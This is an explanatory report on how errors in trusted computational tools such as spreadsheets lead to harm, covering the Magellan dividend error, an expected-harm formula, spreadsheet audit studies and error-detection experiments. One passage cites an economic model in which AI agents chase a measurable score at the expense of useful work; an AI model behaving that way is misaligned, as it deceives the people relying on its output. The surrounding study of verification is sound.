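# Serious harm from computational tools that people trust without checking

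## Computational tools, trust and the path from error to harm

Computational tools, such as spreadsheets, bank risk models, accounting systems and question-answering AI systems, turn inputs into an answer that someone then uses. They have no goals of their own. When they cause serious harm, it is usually because people trust a wrong answer and act on it without checking.

The path from error to harm can begin with a small slip, such as one at Fidelity's Magellan Fund, then the largest mutual fund in the United States. In November 1994 company analysts predicted a year-end distribution of $4.32 a share to about 3 million shareholders. On 5 December Fidelity announced that there would be no distribution, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Magellan to Have No Dividend*. Fidelity's president, J. Gary Burkhead, explained why in a letter to shareholders, which the RISKS Digest (1995), an online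 forum on computer failures, quoted at length. A tax accountant had to copy the fund's net gain or loss from its financial records into a separate spreadsheet, and left out the minus sign on a net capital loss of $1.3 billion. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, which put the estimate off by twice that amount, $2.6 billion. The financial records themselves were correct. A first review missed the error, but the normal process before an actual payout, which included outside auditors, caught it.

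The error did little damage. A spokeswoman said the correction would not affect customers or the fund's price, because the $4.32 was only an estimate, according to Deseret News' *Fidelity says calculation error means no dividend for investors* (1994). Fidelity had been checking estimates less thoroughly than payouts, which was a sensible way to save reviewers' time until an estimate reached the public. Burkhead promised that both would get the same checks in future.

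### Tools and agents

A non-agentic tool returns an output when asked and leaves a person or another system to act on it. Examples include a spreadsheet that adds up the cost of a holiday, a route planner that shows three ways to the airport, and a chatbot that answers a question about visas. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. For example, an agent asked to get its user to Lisbon by Thursday might compare flights, pay for one, and try another airline if the payment fails.

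Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of an AI research group, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his scheme, both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought this made tools much safer, which others dispute. In his reply, *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the user's protection depends on understanding the summary.

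Because the two steps are separable, the same software can often run either way, which makes the distinction less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, describes an AI agent as a model that developers have connected to things such as memory and a web browser, through code known as scaffolding. The model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but the scaffolding adds a loop. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by its cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a minimum threshold for the word and a spectrum above it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy,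 efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

How much a system can do is also separate from how closely people supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a program that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) likewise attributes an agent's range of actions to its tools, and its autonomy to how someone has configured it.

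Whether a person can check a system's output before it takes effect matters more for unchecked error than whether the system is called an agent. If a spreadsheet total flows overnight into a payment run, the spreadsheet is still a tool, but nobody has a chance to check the total before the money is paid. An agent that pauses for approval before every purchase puts its user in much the same position as someone reading a route planner. Both can check the output before anything happens, but that safeguard works only if they do.

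### From a wrong output to a loss

Harm of this kind takes four steps. An output is wrong, no check catches it, someone acts on it, and the action does damage that is hard to undo. Written as an expected value:

Expected harm = N × e × (1 − d) × a × L

- N is the number of outputs that people use over some period.
- e is the probability that an output is wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of existing errors that checkers find before anyone acts, so 1 − d is the share that gets through.
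- a is the probability that someone acts on an error that got through.
- L is the average loss when they do, whoever bears it, after they have undone what they can.

At Magellan, the first review missed the error, but the later one caught it before any money had moved, so the loss stayed small. A similar error at the power company TransAlta in 2003 could not be undone. A trader's cut-and-paste mistake misaligned the company's bids for power contracts, the bids were binding, and the company lost $24 million. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, include both cases in a collection of 121 publicly reported incidents. (They date the Magellan error to January 1995, a month after newspapers had reported the withdrawn dividend.) They conclude that the size of an error rarely explains how much harm it does. Criticality, meaning how much depends on the decision that uses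 the output, explains more. It enters the formula mainly through L.

The five terms are not independent, and the most important link is between e and d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm uses 10,000 outputs a year, 2% of them are wrong, checkers find half the errors, staff act on 90% of the errors that remain, and each such case costs $1,000. Expected harm is $90,000 a year. The firm then buys a better tool that is wrong only 0.5% of the time. If nothing else changed, the harm would fall to $22,500. But reviewers now see an error in every 200 outputs instead of every 50, and they check less carefully. If detection falls to 5%, the harm is $42,750. If the firm also triples its use of the tool, the harm rises to $128,250, more than at the start. The tool may still be a good purchase, since the firm gets three times as much work out of it and the harm per output has fallen by more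 than half. But less careful checking has eliminated 30% of the expected reduction in harm per output.

Psychologists call the human part of this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Checking a reliable tool less often becomes a bias only when scrutiny falls below what the error rate and the stakes justify. Users have trouble noticing when this happens because they judge reliability partly by how an answer looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users trust incorrect AI outputs because the systems present them fluently and confidently. Thorne and Collins cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which greater confidence in AI was associated with less critical thinking, though the association does not show which causes which.

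The formula is exact only if one measures each term among the cases left over by the earlier terms: d among the errors that occur, a among those that checkers miss, and L among the missed errors that people act on. Suppose half of 10,000 outputs are easy, with 0.1% wrong and a detection rate of 90%. The other half are hard, with 3.9% wrong and a detection rate of 10%. Multiplying the averages, a 2% error probability and a 50% detection rate, gives 100 missed errors. The actual number is about 176, nearly all in the hard half, because checkers detect a smaller share of errors in the cases where the tool is wrong more often.

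An expected value also doesn't show whether errors occur one at a time or all together. If 1,000 offices each run a separate calculation every year with a 1% chance of error, about ten will be wrong in an ordinary year. If they all copy one formula with a 1% chance of error, none will be wrong in most years, but all 1,000 will be wrong about once in a century. The expected number of errors is ten a year in both cases. The second pattern is a common-mode failure, in which many users fail at once because they rely on the same tool or assumption. This can also raise L, because no unaffected users remain to notice the problem or absorb the loss. Thorne and Collins expect AI to make spreadsheet errors more like this second pattern. It may remove some small typing slips, but an error in a generated formula may recur wherever people reuse it.

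### Four faults under one word

"Error" covers at least four different faults, and a check that finds one can be useless against another.

A calculation can be wrong. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a finding that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP, and governments cited it in support of austerity. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet and found that its averaging formula left out five countries. (They disputed other parts of the method too, so the formula was only part of the problem.)

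A wrong input can produce a wrong result even when every formula is correct. Magellan's missing sign is one example. Another, which Thorne and Collins cite alongside it, is the mistyped date that cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million. Someone auditing the formulas in the Magellan spreadsheet might have found nothing to correct, but comparing the copied figure with the source records would have exposed the mistake.

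People can also use a sound calculation for the wrong purpose. A route planner for cars may direct a lorry driver to a bridge too low for the lorry. The route is correct for a car, so rerunning the calculation would not reveal the problem.

Finally, people can misread a correct output. Even if the $4.32 had been calculated properly, it would still have been an estimate, as Fidelity's spokeswoman insisted. But Thorne and Collins describe it as a dividend the fund had "already promised", and some shareholders may well have read it the same way.

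These last two faults do not fit the formula easily, because no output is wrong in the narrow sense. To include them, e has to mean the probability that what the user concludes from an output is wrong for the decision at hand. This probability is harder to measure than the number of faulty cells, and finding such faults requires knowing what the decision is.

### Why people skip checks

A check is worth making when it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is e × d × a × L. For example, if a tool is wrong once in 200 uses (e = 0.005), the check finds 60% of errors (d = 0.6), the user acts on every answer (a = 1), and each wrong answer acted on loses $10,000 (L), the check prevents an average of $30 of loss per use. If the check takes $40 worth of time, every user is right to skip it, even though some will lose money on wrong answers.

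If a check costs $20 and prevents $30 in losses, a user who bears the whole loss will do it. If half of the loss falls on a customer or a member of the public, the user would spend $20 to save $15, and will reasonably skip the check. Over a million uses, society forgoes $10 million in net savings.

Several recent economic models apply this reasoning to AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking can fall only so far because checking takes human time. It then becomes rational for each firm to deploy unverified output, because the firm keeps the gains and shares the risk with everyone else. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats society's capacity to scrutinise AI output as a public good. People who hand their thinking over to AI lose some skill and may take that loss into account,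 but they have no reason to count what others lose when fewer people can spot a mistake.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay to verify the work of AI agents, which might otherwise chase a measurable score at the expense of useful work. Owners in the model do not necessarily buy too little verification. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. Moving some money from AI capacity to verification is still beneficial in the model, but the case for simply adding more checks depends on the common risk.

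All three results depend on assumptions about costs and about who bears the losses, and they do not establish how much people actually check. They do help show where the problem lies. When the person who skips the check also bears the loss, outsiders have little reason to interfere. The case for rules and shared checking is strongest when strangers bear the loss, or when one fault affects everybody at once.

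### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about the terms of the formula comes from very different sources. Field audits, in which outsiders inspect spreadsheets that an organisation already uses, provide evidence about e. Thorne and Collins estimate that roughly one to five percent of formula cells are usually wrong. Audits seldom show whether anyone acted on the faulty cells. Experiments on error detection are the best source for d, because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there are to find. However, the participants are usually working on an unfamiliar file with nothing at stake.

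Collected incident reports show that errors do lead to losses and what those losses look like, but they cannot establish how often this happens. Thorne and Collins say that their collection over-represents severe and public cases, and that errors that drew little notice and near misses are largely absent. Official inquiries examine a single case in more depth, since investigators can read internal documents and question the staff. But they begin from a known disaster and can rarely determine how often the same shortcuts caused no harm elsewhere. Supervisory guidance sets out what regulators expect of the firms they oversee, which is weak evidence that firms comply or that compliance works.

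Studies of people using AI come closest to observing reliance directly. The researcher can make the tool give a wrong answer and see whether the person follows it, which gives evidence about d and a together. Most of the tasks are short, and the models soon become outdated. Multiplying an error rate from one of these literatures by a detection rate from another gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the errors in the first may be much harder to find than those in the second.

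## Field audits: how often spreadsheets in use are wrong

Field auditors find errors in most of the spreadsheets they inspect. Usually only around 1% or 2% of formula cells are wrong, but a working spreadsheet can have thousands of formulas. Researchers disagree about how much the errors matter, because many don't affect any result while a few change a figure by millions of dollars.

### Panko's tally

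Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has been collecting field audits of spreadsheets since the 1990s. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, lists six sources covering 85 spreadsheets. Inspectors spent several days on each spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of them.

Hicks's team of three at the telephone company NYNEX checked one large capital-budgeting spreadsheet the way software firms inspect code, and found 45 errors. Lukasik rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modelling language, so that mistakes would show up as differences between the original and rebuilt versions. Butler examined spreadsheets that British businesses had submitted with their taxes. The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG reported on commercial audits, as did Lawrence and Lee, who reviewed models for financing large projects.

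The audits also had different thresholds for what counted as an error. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) gives some of these thresholds in footnotes to an earlier version of the tally.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | No minimum size given |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Spreadsheet off by at least 5% |
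| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | No minimum size given |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors large enough to raise the tax due |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2001 | 30 | 100% | Issues that auditors raised on a first review |
| All | 85 | 94% | |

The 2016 table gives cell error rates for only three of the 85 spreadsheets: 1.2% for the one Hicks inspected, and 2.2% and 2.5% for Lukasik's two. The 2000 version also gave a rate of 0.4% for Butler's seven. Panko thought those seven might have been careful, simple accounts, but also that Butler's technique probably could not catch most errors.

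The last audit in the table, by Lawrence and Lee, is the most doubtful. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) points out that this audit covered first versions of spreadsheets, which the developers then revised six times on average. The auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of the formulas, but nobody reported how many of these were real errors. Leaving out these 30 spreadsheets hardly changes the headline figure, since 50 of the other 55 (91%) had errors. But the average cell error rate falls from 5.2%, which Panko had earlier published based on 43 spreadsheets, to 1.3%, based on 13.

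### Why older audits found fewer errors

Panko's 2000 tally also included several older audits, and 24% of all 367 spreadsheets had errors. Among the 54 spreadsheets from audits in 1997 or later, 91% did. Panko attributes the difference mainly to auditing technique, since most of the older methods were unlikely to catch a majority of errors. In a 1993 study by Cragg and King, for example, a single auditor spent about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five.

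Differing definitions of an error also explain much of the difference. Davies and Ikin examined 19 spreadsheets in 1987, and the tally lists their error rate as 21% because four had serious errors. But 14 had at least one fault, so counting faults of any kind would have given a rate of 74%.

The overall figure also depends heavily on one source. Butler's earlier audit of 273 small-business tax returns supplied three-quarters of the 367 spreadsheets. It counted only errors that led to more tax, and found them in 11%. Butler's later audit used the same threshold and found such errors in six of seven spreadsheets. Selection may explain much of the increase, because the British tax authority's procedure was to screen spreadsheets first and inspect in detail only those that looked risky.

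Reviewers can arrive at very different averages depending on which studies and definitions they choose. *Do Spreadsheet Errors Lead to Bad Decisions?* cites a 2003 review of a dozen studies in which an average of 46% of spreadsheets had errors.

### From cells to whole spreadsheets

A low cell error rate is compatible with errors in nearly every spreadsheet. Suppose that each formula has a probability p of being wrong. It is right with probability 1 − p, and if errors occur independently of each other, n formulas are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one error is therefore:

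1 − (1 − p)^n

If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 150 formulas has a 78% chance of containing an error, and one with 350 has a 97% chance. An error becomes more likely than not at 69 formulas.

Here n is the number of unique formulas. A formula copied down a column counts once, because the copies repeat any mistake in the original. Copying can also go wrong, but that is a separate source of error. In *Correctness is not enough*, Pryor (2008) applied the calculation to six spreadsheets she had reviewed. One of them had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas. Excluding one spreadsheet that did most of its work in macros, the other five had between 164 and 351 unique formulas, which gives error probabilities of 81% to 97% at p = 1%.

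The p in this calculation is a share of unique formulas, while audits usually report a share of cells. Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2008) counted both in *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*. A computer-science student spent ten weeks auditing three large workbooks in the accounting department of an international company, and counted only errors that the spreadsheet's creator confirmed. The student found 1,832 wrong cells, which is 3.0% of all non-empty cells or 5.0% of formula cells. Other authors usually quote the 3.0% next to rates that other auditors calculated for formula cells alone. The 1,832 wrong cells came from 109 separate mistakes that had been copied across cells. The workbooks had 1,859 unique formulas, so the error rate per unique formula was 5.9%.

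Only 24 of the 109 mistakes were giving wrong results when the student found them. These made up 1.3% of unique formulas, so p = 1% is about right for this company if one counts only these active errors. Two-thirds of the wrong cells held a typed number where a formula belonged, often because a clerk had noticed a wrong result and typed the right one over it. Such a cell stays correct until an input changes. None of the wrong results was large enough to have done the company serious damage, but its staff had been convinced before the audit that it would find nothing.

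The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. Someone who misunderstands a tax rule may get it wrong in every formula that uses it, and some people are much more careful than others. When errors cluster, fewer spreadsheets contain errors for the same average error rate. Suppose half of all spreadsheets have an error rate of 0.1% per formula and the other half 1.9%, which keeps the average at 1%. With 150 unique formulas each, 14% of the careful half and 94% of the careless half would contain an error. Overall, 54% would contain an error, compared with 78% in the simple calculation.

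An error somewhere in a spreadsheet does not always make the final result wrong, so Panko counts cells in cascades, which are chains of calculations where each one feeds the next. If 100 cells feed one result, the chance that it is wrong is 63% at a cell error rate of 1% and over 99% at a rate of 5%. He considers 100 cells plausible because business spreadsheets are so large. A sample of 9,120 spreadsheets from the bankrupt energy company Enron contained more than 20 million formula cells, or about 2,200 per spreadsheet. But size alone does not show how many of those formulas feed any one result.

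### Fifty spreadsheets without their developers

Powell, Baker and Lawson, of Dartmouth College's business school, considered the older evidence too thin for a reliable estimate and ran their own audits. For the first, reported in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), they gathered 50 spreadsheets from consulting firms, a bank, an energy company, a college, a state agency, business-school contacts and software companies' websites. They asked for important spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. They excluded very small ones, those without formulas, and some with broken links or complex macros.

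The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They followed a written eleven-step protocol. Two auditing programs first mapped each sheet and flagged suspicious cells, and the auditors then read every formula they had not already reviewed. They could not consult the developers, so they counted a formula as wrong only when they were confident that it was. The senior researchers reviewed every audit.

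The researchers found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, the same 94% that Panko had reported. There were 483 errors affecting 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of the 270,722 formula cells. This count includes poor practice, mainly numbers typed directly into formulas. Such numbers are often harmless, but if a sheet lists inflation as 4% among its inputs while a formula uses 3.5%, changing the input will not change the result. The researchers counted such a case as a wrong result. When they counted only wrong results, they found 281 errors in 43 spreadsheets (86%), affecting 0.87% of the formula cells.

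Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) report in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* that an audit took 3.25 hours on average. This is not much longer than the two hours Cragg and King took in 1993, and far less than the several days spent on each spreadsheet for Panko's 94% figure. Time therefore only partly explains why older audits found less. The Dartmouth auditors had software and a checklist, and they counted things that earlier auditors may have ignored.

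The software was useful but would have been a poor substitute for a person. One program ran 25 automatic tests, but 90% of their warnings were about error-free cells, and they missed 64% of the error cells that the auditors eventually found. Colour-coded maps showing where a formula broke the pattern of its neighbours rarely raised false alarms and led the auditors to more errors than any other method.

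Few of the spreadsheets had an error rate close to the average. On the wider definition, nearly half had rates below 2%, several had rates above 10%, and one reached 28%. One spreadsheet contained 1,711 of the 4,855 error cells, while the median among the 47 faulty spreadsheets was 41 error cells. The compounding formula ignores this clustering but still does fairly well here. The median spreadsheet had 105 or 193 unique formulas, depending on which program counted them, so with p = 1% the formula predicts that 65% or 86% of spreadsheets that size contain an error. The auditors found wrong results in 86%. The match is partly luck, since the true error rate per unique formula is unknown.

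### Twenty-five spreadsheets with their developers

The 50-spreadsheet audit could not establish whether the errors made any difference, so Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited another 25 with help from the people who had built them. Five volunteers at each of five organisations (two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college) supplied one spreadsheet each. Two researchers independently audited each spreadsheet, pooled their findings, and went through every issue with the developer. They then corrected each confirmed error and recorded how much this changed the most important figure affected.

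The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors and the other 264 were poor practice or not problems at all. The errors were in 16 of the 25 spreadsheets. This 64% is well below the 94% and 86% of the earlier audit, partly because the researchers now ignored most numbers typed into formulas. The developers' explanations may also have lowered the figure. It is impossible to know how many of the 281 wrong results in the earlier audit would still have been judged wrong after a talk with the developer.

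Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any number, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. The other 70 changed at least one figure. The researchers could calculate a percentage change for 66 of these, and it was under 10% for 47. Four errors changed a figure by more than 100%. The largest error in money terms was over $110 million, in a workbook from one of the two largest organisations.

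Here too the errors were concentrated. Two of the 25 workbooks, both from the same organisation, accounted for 66 of the 117 errors, while two others from that organisation had none. One small consulting company had no errors in any of its five spreadsheets, which Powell and colleagues describe as works of art. Near-perfect spreadsheets are therefore possible, at least for highly educated staff in a firm that insists on them.

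When the researchers asked what kept people from building better spreadsheets, developers mentioned time pressure most often. Others had inherited an old design, or the job had changed while they were working on it. Most did no formal testing. Most developers recognised an error as soon as someone pointed it out, so lack of knowledge was rarely the problem. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had left it alone because the answer was right or close enough.

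### Quality and stakes

Powell and colleagues saw no sign that firms put their best work into their most important spreadsheets. One of the best in their sample scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake might give someone two shifts in a row and somebody would almost certainly notice. Among the worst were those that a major financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities of billions of dollars. They were extremely complex, hard to understand and prone to error.

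This was an impression, as the researchers had not measured the stakes. It may also be a poor guide to effort, because calculating taxes for many states and countries is harder than filling a rota. The financial firm could have taken more care and still made more mistakes. The reason for the mistakes doesn't change the expected harm. Total harm would be smaller than the averages suggest if error rates were lowest where losses would be highest, but these audits give no reason to assume that.

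### Do the errors matter?

Panko regards the research as unanimous that errors are rare per cell but a large spreadsheet very probably has at least one wrong bottom-line value, and that developers are much too confident. He also draws on evidence from outside the field audits. In four large collections of software inspections, programmers had made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, and people building spreadsheets in laboratory studies made them in 3.9% of cells. If people err at about this rate in many tasks of similar difficulty, office spreadsheets are unlikely to be an exception.

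Powell and colleagues at Dartmouth agree that errors are common, but argue that nobody can yet say accurately how common, because studies differ in how they define an error, how they search for errors and which spreadsheets they choose. They also warn against applying laboratory error rates to spreadsheets in the field, which are larger, often have several authors and stay in use for a long time. After measuring the effects of errors in 25 workbooks, they concluded that many errors are benign and devastating ones are rare, though they offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

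The two sides partly count different things. Panko counts spreadsheets with at least one error, while the claim that most errors are benign is about individual errors. The results for the 25 workbooks look less reassuring when counted by workbook. Eleven had at least one error that changed a number. In eight, an error changed a figure by more than 10%, and in six, an error changed a figure by more than $10 million. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular workbook needs to know the chance that it contains at least one large error, and eight out of 25 is a high share. The estimate is imprecise, though. Even if the workbooks had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 17% and 52%.

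A large change in a figure does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. Many of the spreadsheets calculated hundreds or thousands of figures that fed into nothing else, though the researchers had expected most to produce a few key results. A large error might therefore affect only a number that nobody used. This weakens Panko's argument from cascades, which depends on many formulas feeding the same result. Few of the developers thought the errors made their spreadsheets useless, though they were judging their own work.

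Other evidence on impact is mostly opinion, and it varies widely. Professional spreadsheet auditors whom Panko interviewed in 2003 estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors, whereas KPMG had reported major errors in 91%. Both figures can be right only if they cover different kinds of spreadsheets or use different definitions of "serious". Powell and colleagues also cite interviews by Caulkins and others, in which 25 of 44 managers agreed that spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions.

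The audits are strong evidence that most sizeable spreadsheets contain at least one error. They do not establish that most give a materially wrong answer to the question they were built for, because none of the auditors followed a spreadsheet from the original problem through to the decision.

### What the auditors could not see

None of these samples is random, and the way they were selected could have made the error rates too high or too low. Pryor notes that people may submit a spreadsheet for audit because they suspect it is wrong, or because it is so useful that others have already checked it closely. The volunteers in the 25-workbook audit were supposed to choose something they had built in the past year and understood well, which probably favoured better spreadsheets. Some of the 50 came from software companies' showcases and had presumably been tested by their authors. But the Dartmouth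 researchers deliberately excluded very small spreadsheets, which they believe are very common and which have fewer formulas to get wrong. The 94% is therefore an estimate for substantial working spreadsheets, not all spreadsheets.

Auditors could rarely check whether the input data was right. Only six of the 483 errors in the 50-spreadsheet audit were wrong inputs, mostly because the auditors had no source records to compare the inputs with. When Caulkins and others asked 45 managers what kinds of spreadsheet error they had come across, inaccurate data was the most frequent answer. Even the original developers would often have trouble checking, because few spreadsheets record where their numbers came from. Pryor describes a standard procedure in which staff opened a second spreadsheet, changed its settings, copied the results across and closed it, often without saving, so there was no record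 of the assumptions behind the copied figures.

An audit of formulas also cannot show whether a spreadsheet models the wrong problem, and sometimes nobody can say what the right problem is. In one of Pryor's reviews, a central question was whether a spreadsheet correctly handled capital allowances, a form of tax relief, but nobody was willing to say how it should handle them. The developer had been told only to copy the method from another spreadsheet, which had no documentation and turned out to have come from a competitor under dubious circumstances.

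The evidence is also old. The latest audit in Panko's 2016 table dates from 2001, and the Dartmouth team had finished both of its audits by 2007. Collections such as Enron's have since given researchers far more spreadsheets to study, but researchers can't ask the developers of archived spreadsheets what a formula was meant to do. All the audits described here examined formulas that people wrote, so their error rates may not apply to formulas that AI writes.

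Finally, auditors do not know how many errors they have missed. In laboratory tests, people working alone often miss about half of the errors. Having two people audit each workbook helps, but an error that both overlook still goes uncounted. Powell and colleagues believe their figures for the 50 spreadsheets are almost certainly too low.

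## Experiments on finding errors in spreadsheets and code

People avoid errors much more reliably than they find them afterwards. Panko reported in 2016 that, across 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and made errors in 3.9% of cells. In nine other experiments, more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found 60% of the errors on average. The researchers had usually planted ("seeded") these errors.

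If 3.9% of cells are wrong, an inspector who finds 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms still judges more than 98% of all cells correctly. This may partly explain why inspection feels more successful than it is.

Spreadsheets are not unusually hard to check, since people also miss errors in text and code. Panko reports that proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. A programmer working alone typically finds 20% to 40% of the errors when inspecting code.

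### Errors that leave no trace

For a master's thesis in 2004, Warren Anderson seeded a spreadsheet with 15 errors (Panko's review counts 14). He then asked 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, to find them. He also ran 11 auditing programs on the same file, giving partial credit for near misses. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, list the results for every error, including these:

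| Seeded error | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| "25" typed instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup function | 6% | 9% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
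| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

No error was obvious to everyone, and nobody found all of them. Three had detection rates below 10%.

People found the omitted variable more often than any other error, although researchers usually describe omissions as the hardest errors to see. This is probably because the formula was on the sheet and looked incomplete, whereas an item missing from the whole model leaves an inspector with nothing to look at.

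In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to calculate a bid for building a wall with a crew of two working three eight-hour days, a problem that needed almost no specialist knowledge. Of the students' 30 errors, 17 were omissions, and 11 of those came from forgetting that the crew had two people. This mistake alone cuts the bid for a brick wall from $1,373 to $998. Every formula may look sensible, and only someone who goes back to the description of the job will notice the missing worker.

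Nineteen students with wrong answers then received 20 minutes of instruction and tried to debug their own spreadsheets, but only three succeeded. Panko suspected that people are worse at finding their own errors than other people's, because the misunderstanding that caused an error also keeps them from seeing it. However, the sample is very small, and omissions were more common here than in most seeded spreadsheets, which could explain much of the difference. He later cited proofreading research that does not support the common belief that people are bad at catching their own errors.

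In a 1984 study, Carl Martin Allwood watched students solve statistics problems and recorded 327 errors, along with whether the students noticed them as they worked. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports that the students caught 83% of execution errors, such as slips in arithmetic, but only 48% of errors in choosing a solution method and 25% of errors in higher-level mathematics. They caught none of the steps they had skipped, which made up 9% of the original errors but 29% of those left at the end. Checking therefore changes the mix of errors as well as the number, leaving a larger share of the kinds that are harder to find.

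### Three inspectors instead of one

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in 20 teams of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and teams found 83%. When they met, the teams only pooled errors that members had already found, and one team left out an error that a member had found alone.

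If each inspector had an independent 63% chance of catching any given error, all three would miss it about 5% of the time (0.37³), and teams would have found about 95% of the errors. They found 83%, so an error that one person overlooks is more likely than average to escape the other two.

This can happen even when inspectors do not influence each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each inspector has a 95% chance of finding an easy error and a 31% chance of finding a hard one. One inspector would find 63% of the errors on average. Three inspectors together would find almost all the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones, or about 84% overall, which is close to what Panko's teams achieved.

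In other experiments, too, three people caught more errors than one, but fewer than they would have if their misses were independent. In Bishop and McDaid (2008), *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58% of seeded errors on average. The researchers then pooled the results of every possible trio and got 81%, compared with the 93% expected if misses were independent. In a 1997 experiment on program code by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of seeded errors and teams of three found 44%, compared with an expected 54%.

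A second or third inspector helps most if they are likely to miss different errors from the others. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans large environmental projects, adopted a version of this idea after opponents in legal disputes found errors in its models. According to Aurigemma and Panko, it now requires a team that includes experts in the subject and experts in the software to inspect each new model.

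### What an inspection leaves behind

Detecting 83% of errors may not be enough when one wrong formula can spoil a spreadsheet's result. If a spreadsheet has 200 unique formulas, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. An inspector who finds 63% of errors reduces the error rate per formula to 0.02 × 0.37 = 0.74%, and a team that finds 83% reduces it to 0.34%.

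| Inspection | Expected wrong formulas | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 98% |
| One inspector | 1.5 | 77% |
| Team of three, as in Panko's experiment | 0.7 | 49% |
| Three inspectors with independent misses | 0.2 | 18% |

After the team removes more than four-fifths of the errors, the spreadsheet still has about an even chance of containing one. With the easy and hard errors described above, a second team would lower this chance to about 19%. It would fall to 11% if the second team were as effective as the first, but the remaining errors are mostly hard ones.

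These figures are based on the assumptions that errors occur independently, that every formula has the same error rate, and that the detection rates from small student exercises apply. They don't account for anything missing from the model. They are also based on the assumption that whoever finds an error fixes it correctly, which Bishop and McDaid found was often untrue. One formula in their spreadsheet referred to the wrong cell on another sheet and also multiplied a figure by four when it was already an annual total. Of 13 professionals, 38% corrected the formula, while another 46% noticed a problem but replaced the formula with another wrong one. Most of the second group fixed the reference but left the multiplication.

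### A hundred lines an hour

Software companies have had a formal procedure for finding errors in code since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan developed code inspection at IBM. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes the steps. A moderator chooses the team and prepares the material. An opening meeting explains the program, since people cannot judge whether code is right without knowing what it is for. Each inspector studies the code alone, then the team meets to go through the logic, with one person paraphrasing it and another recording errors. The developer then makes the corrections, and someone checks them. The team records how long the inspection took and what it found, so that the company can see which practices work.

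Inspectors have to work slowly. In a 2016 review, Panko recommends sessions of about an hour, because attention fades, and a pace of about 100 lines an hour. In a 2007 paper, he allowed up to two hours and 200 lines an hour. Data from software companies support limiting the pace. Basili and Perricone reported that inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when working at 50 lines an hour, compared with 0.6% at 200. In Russell's data, the figure fell from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750.

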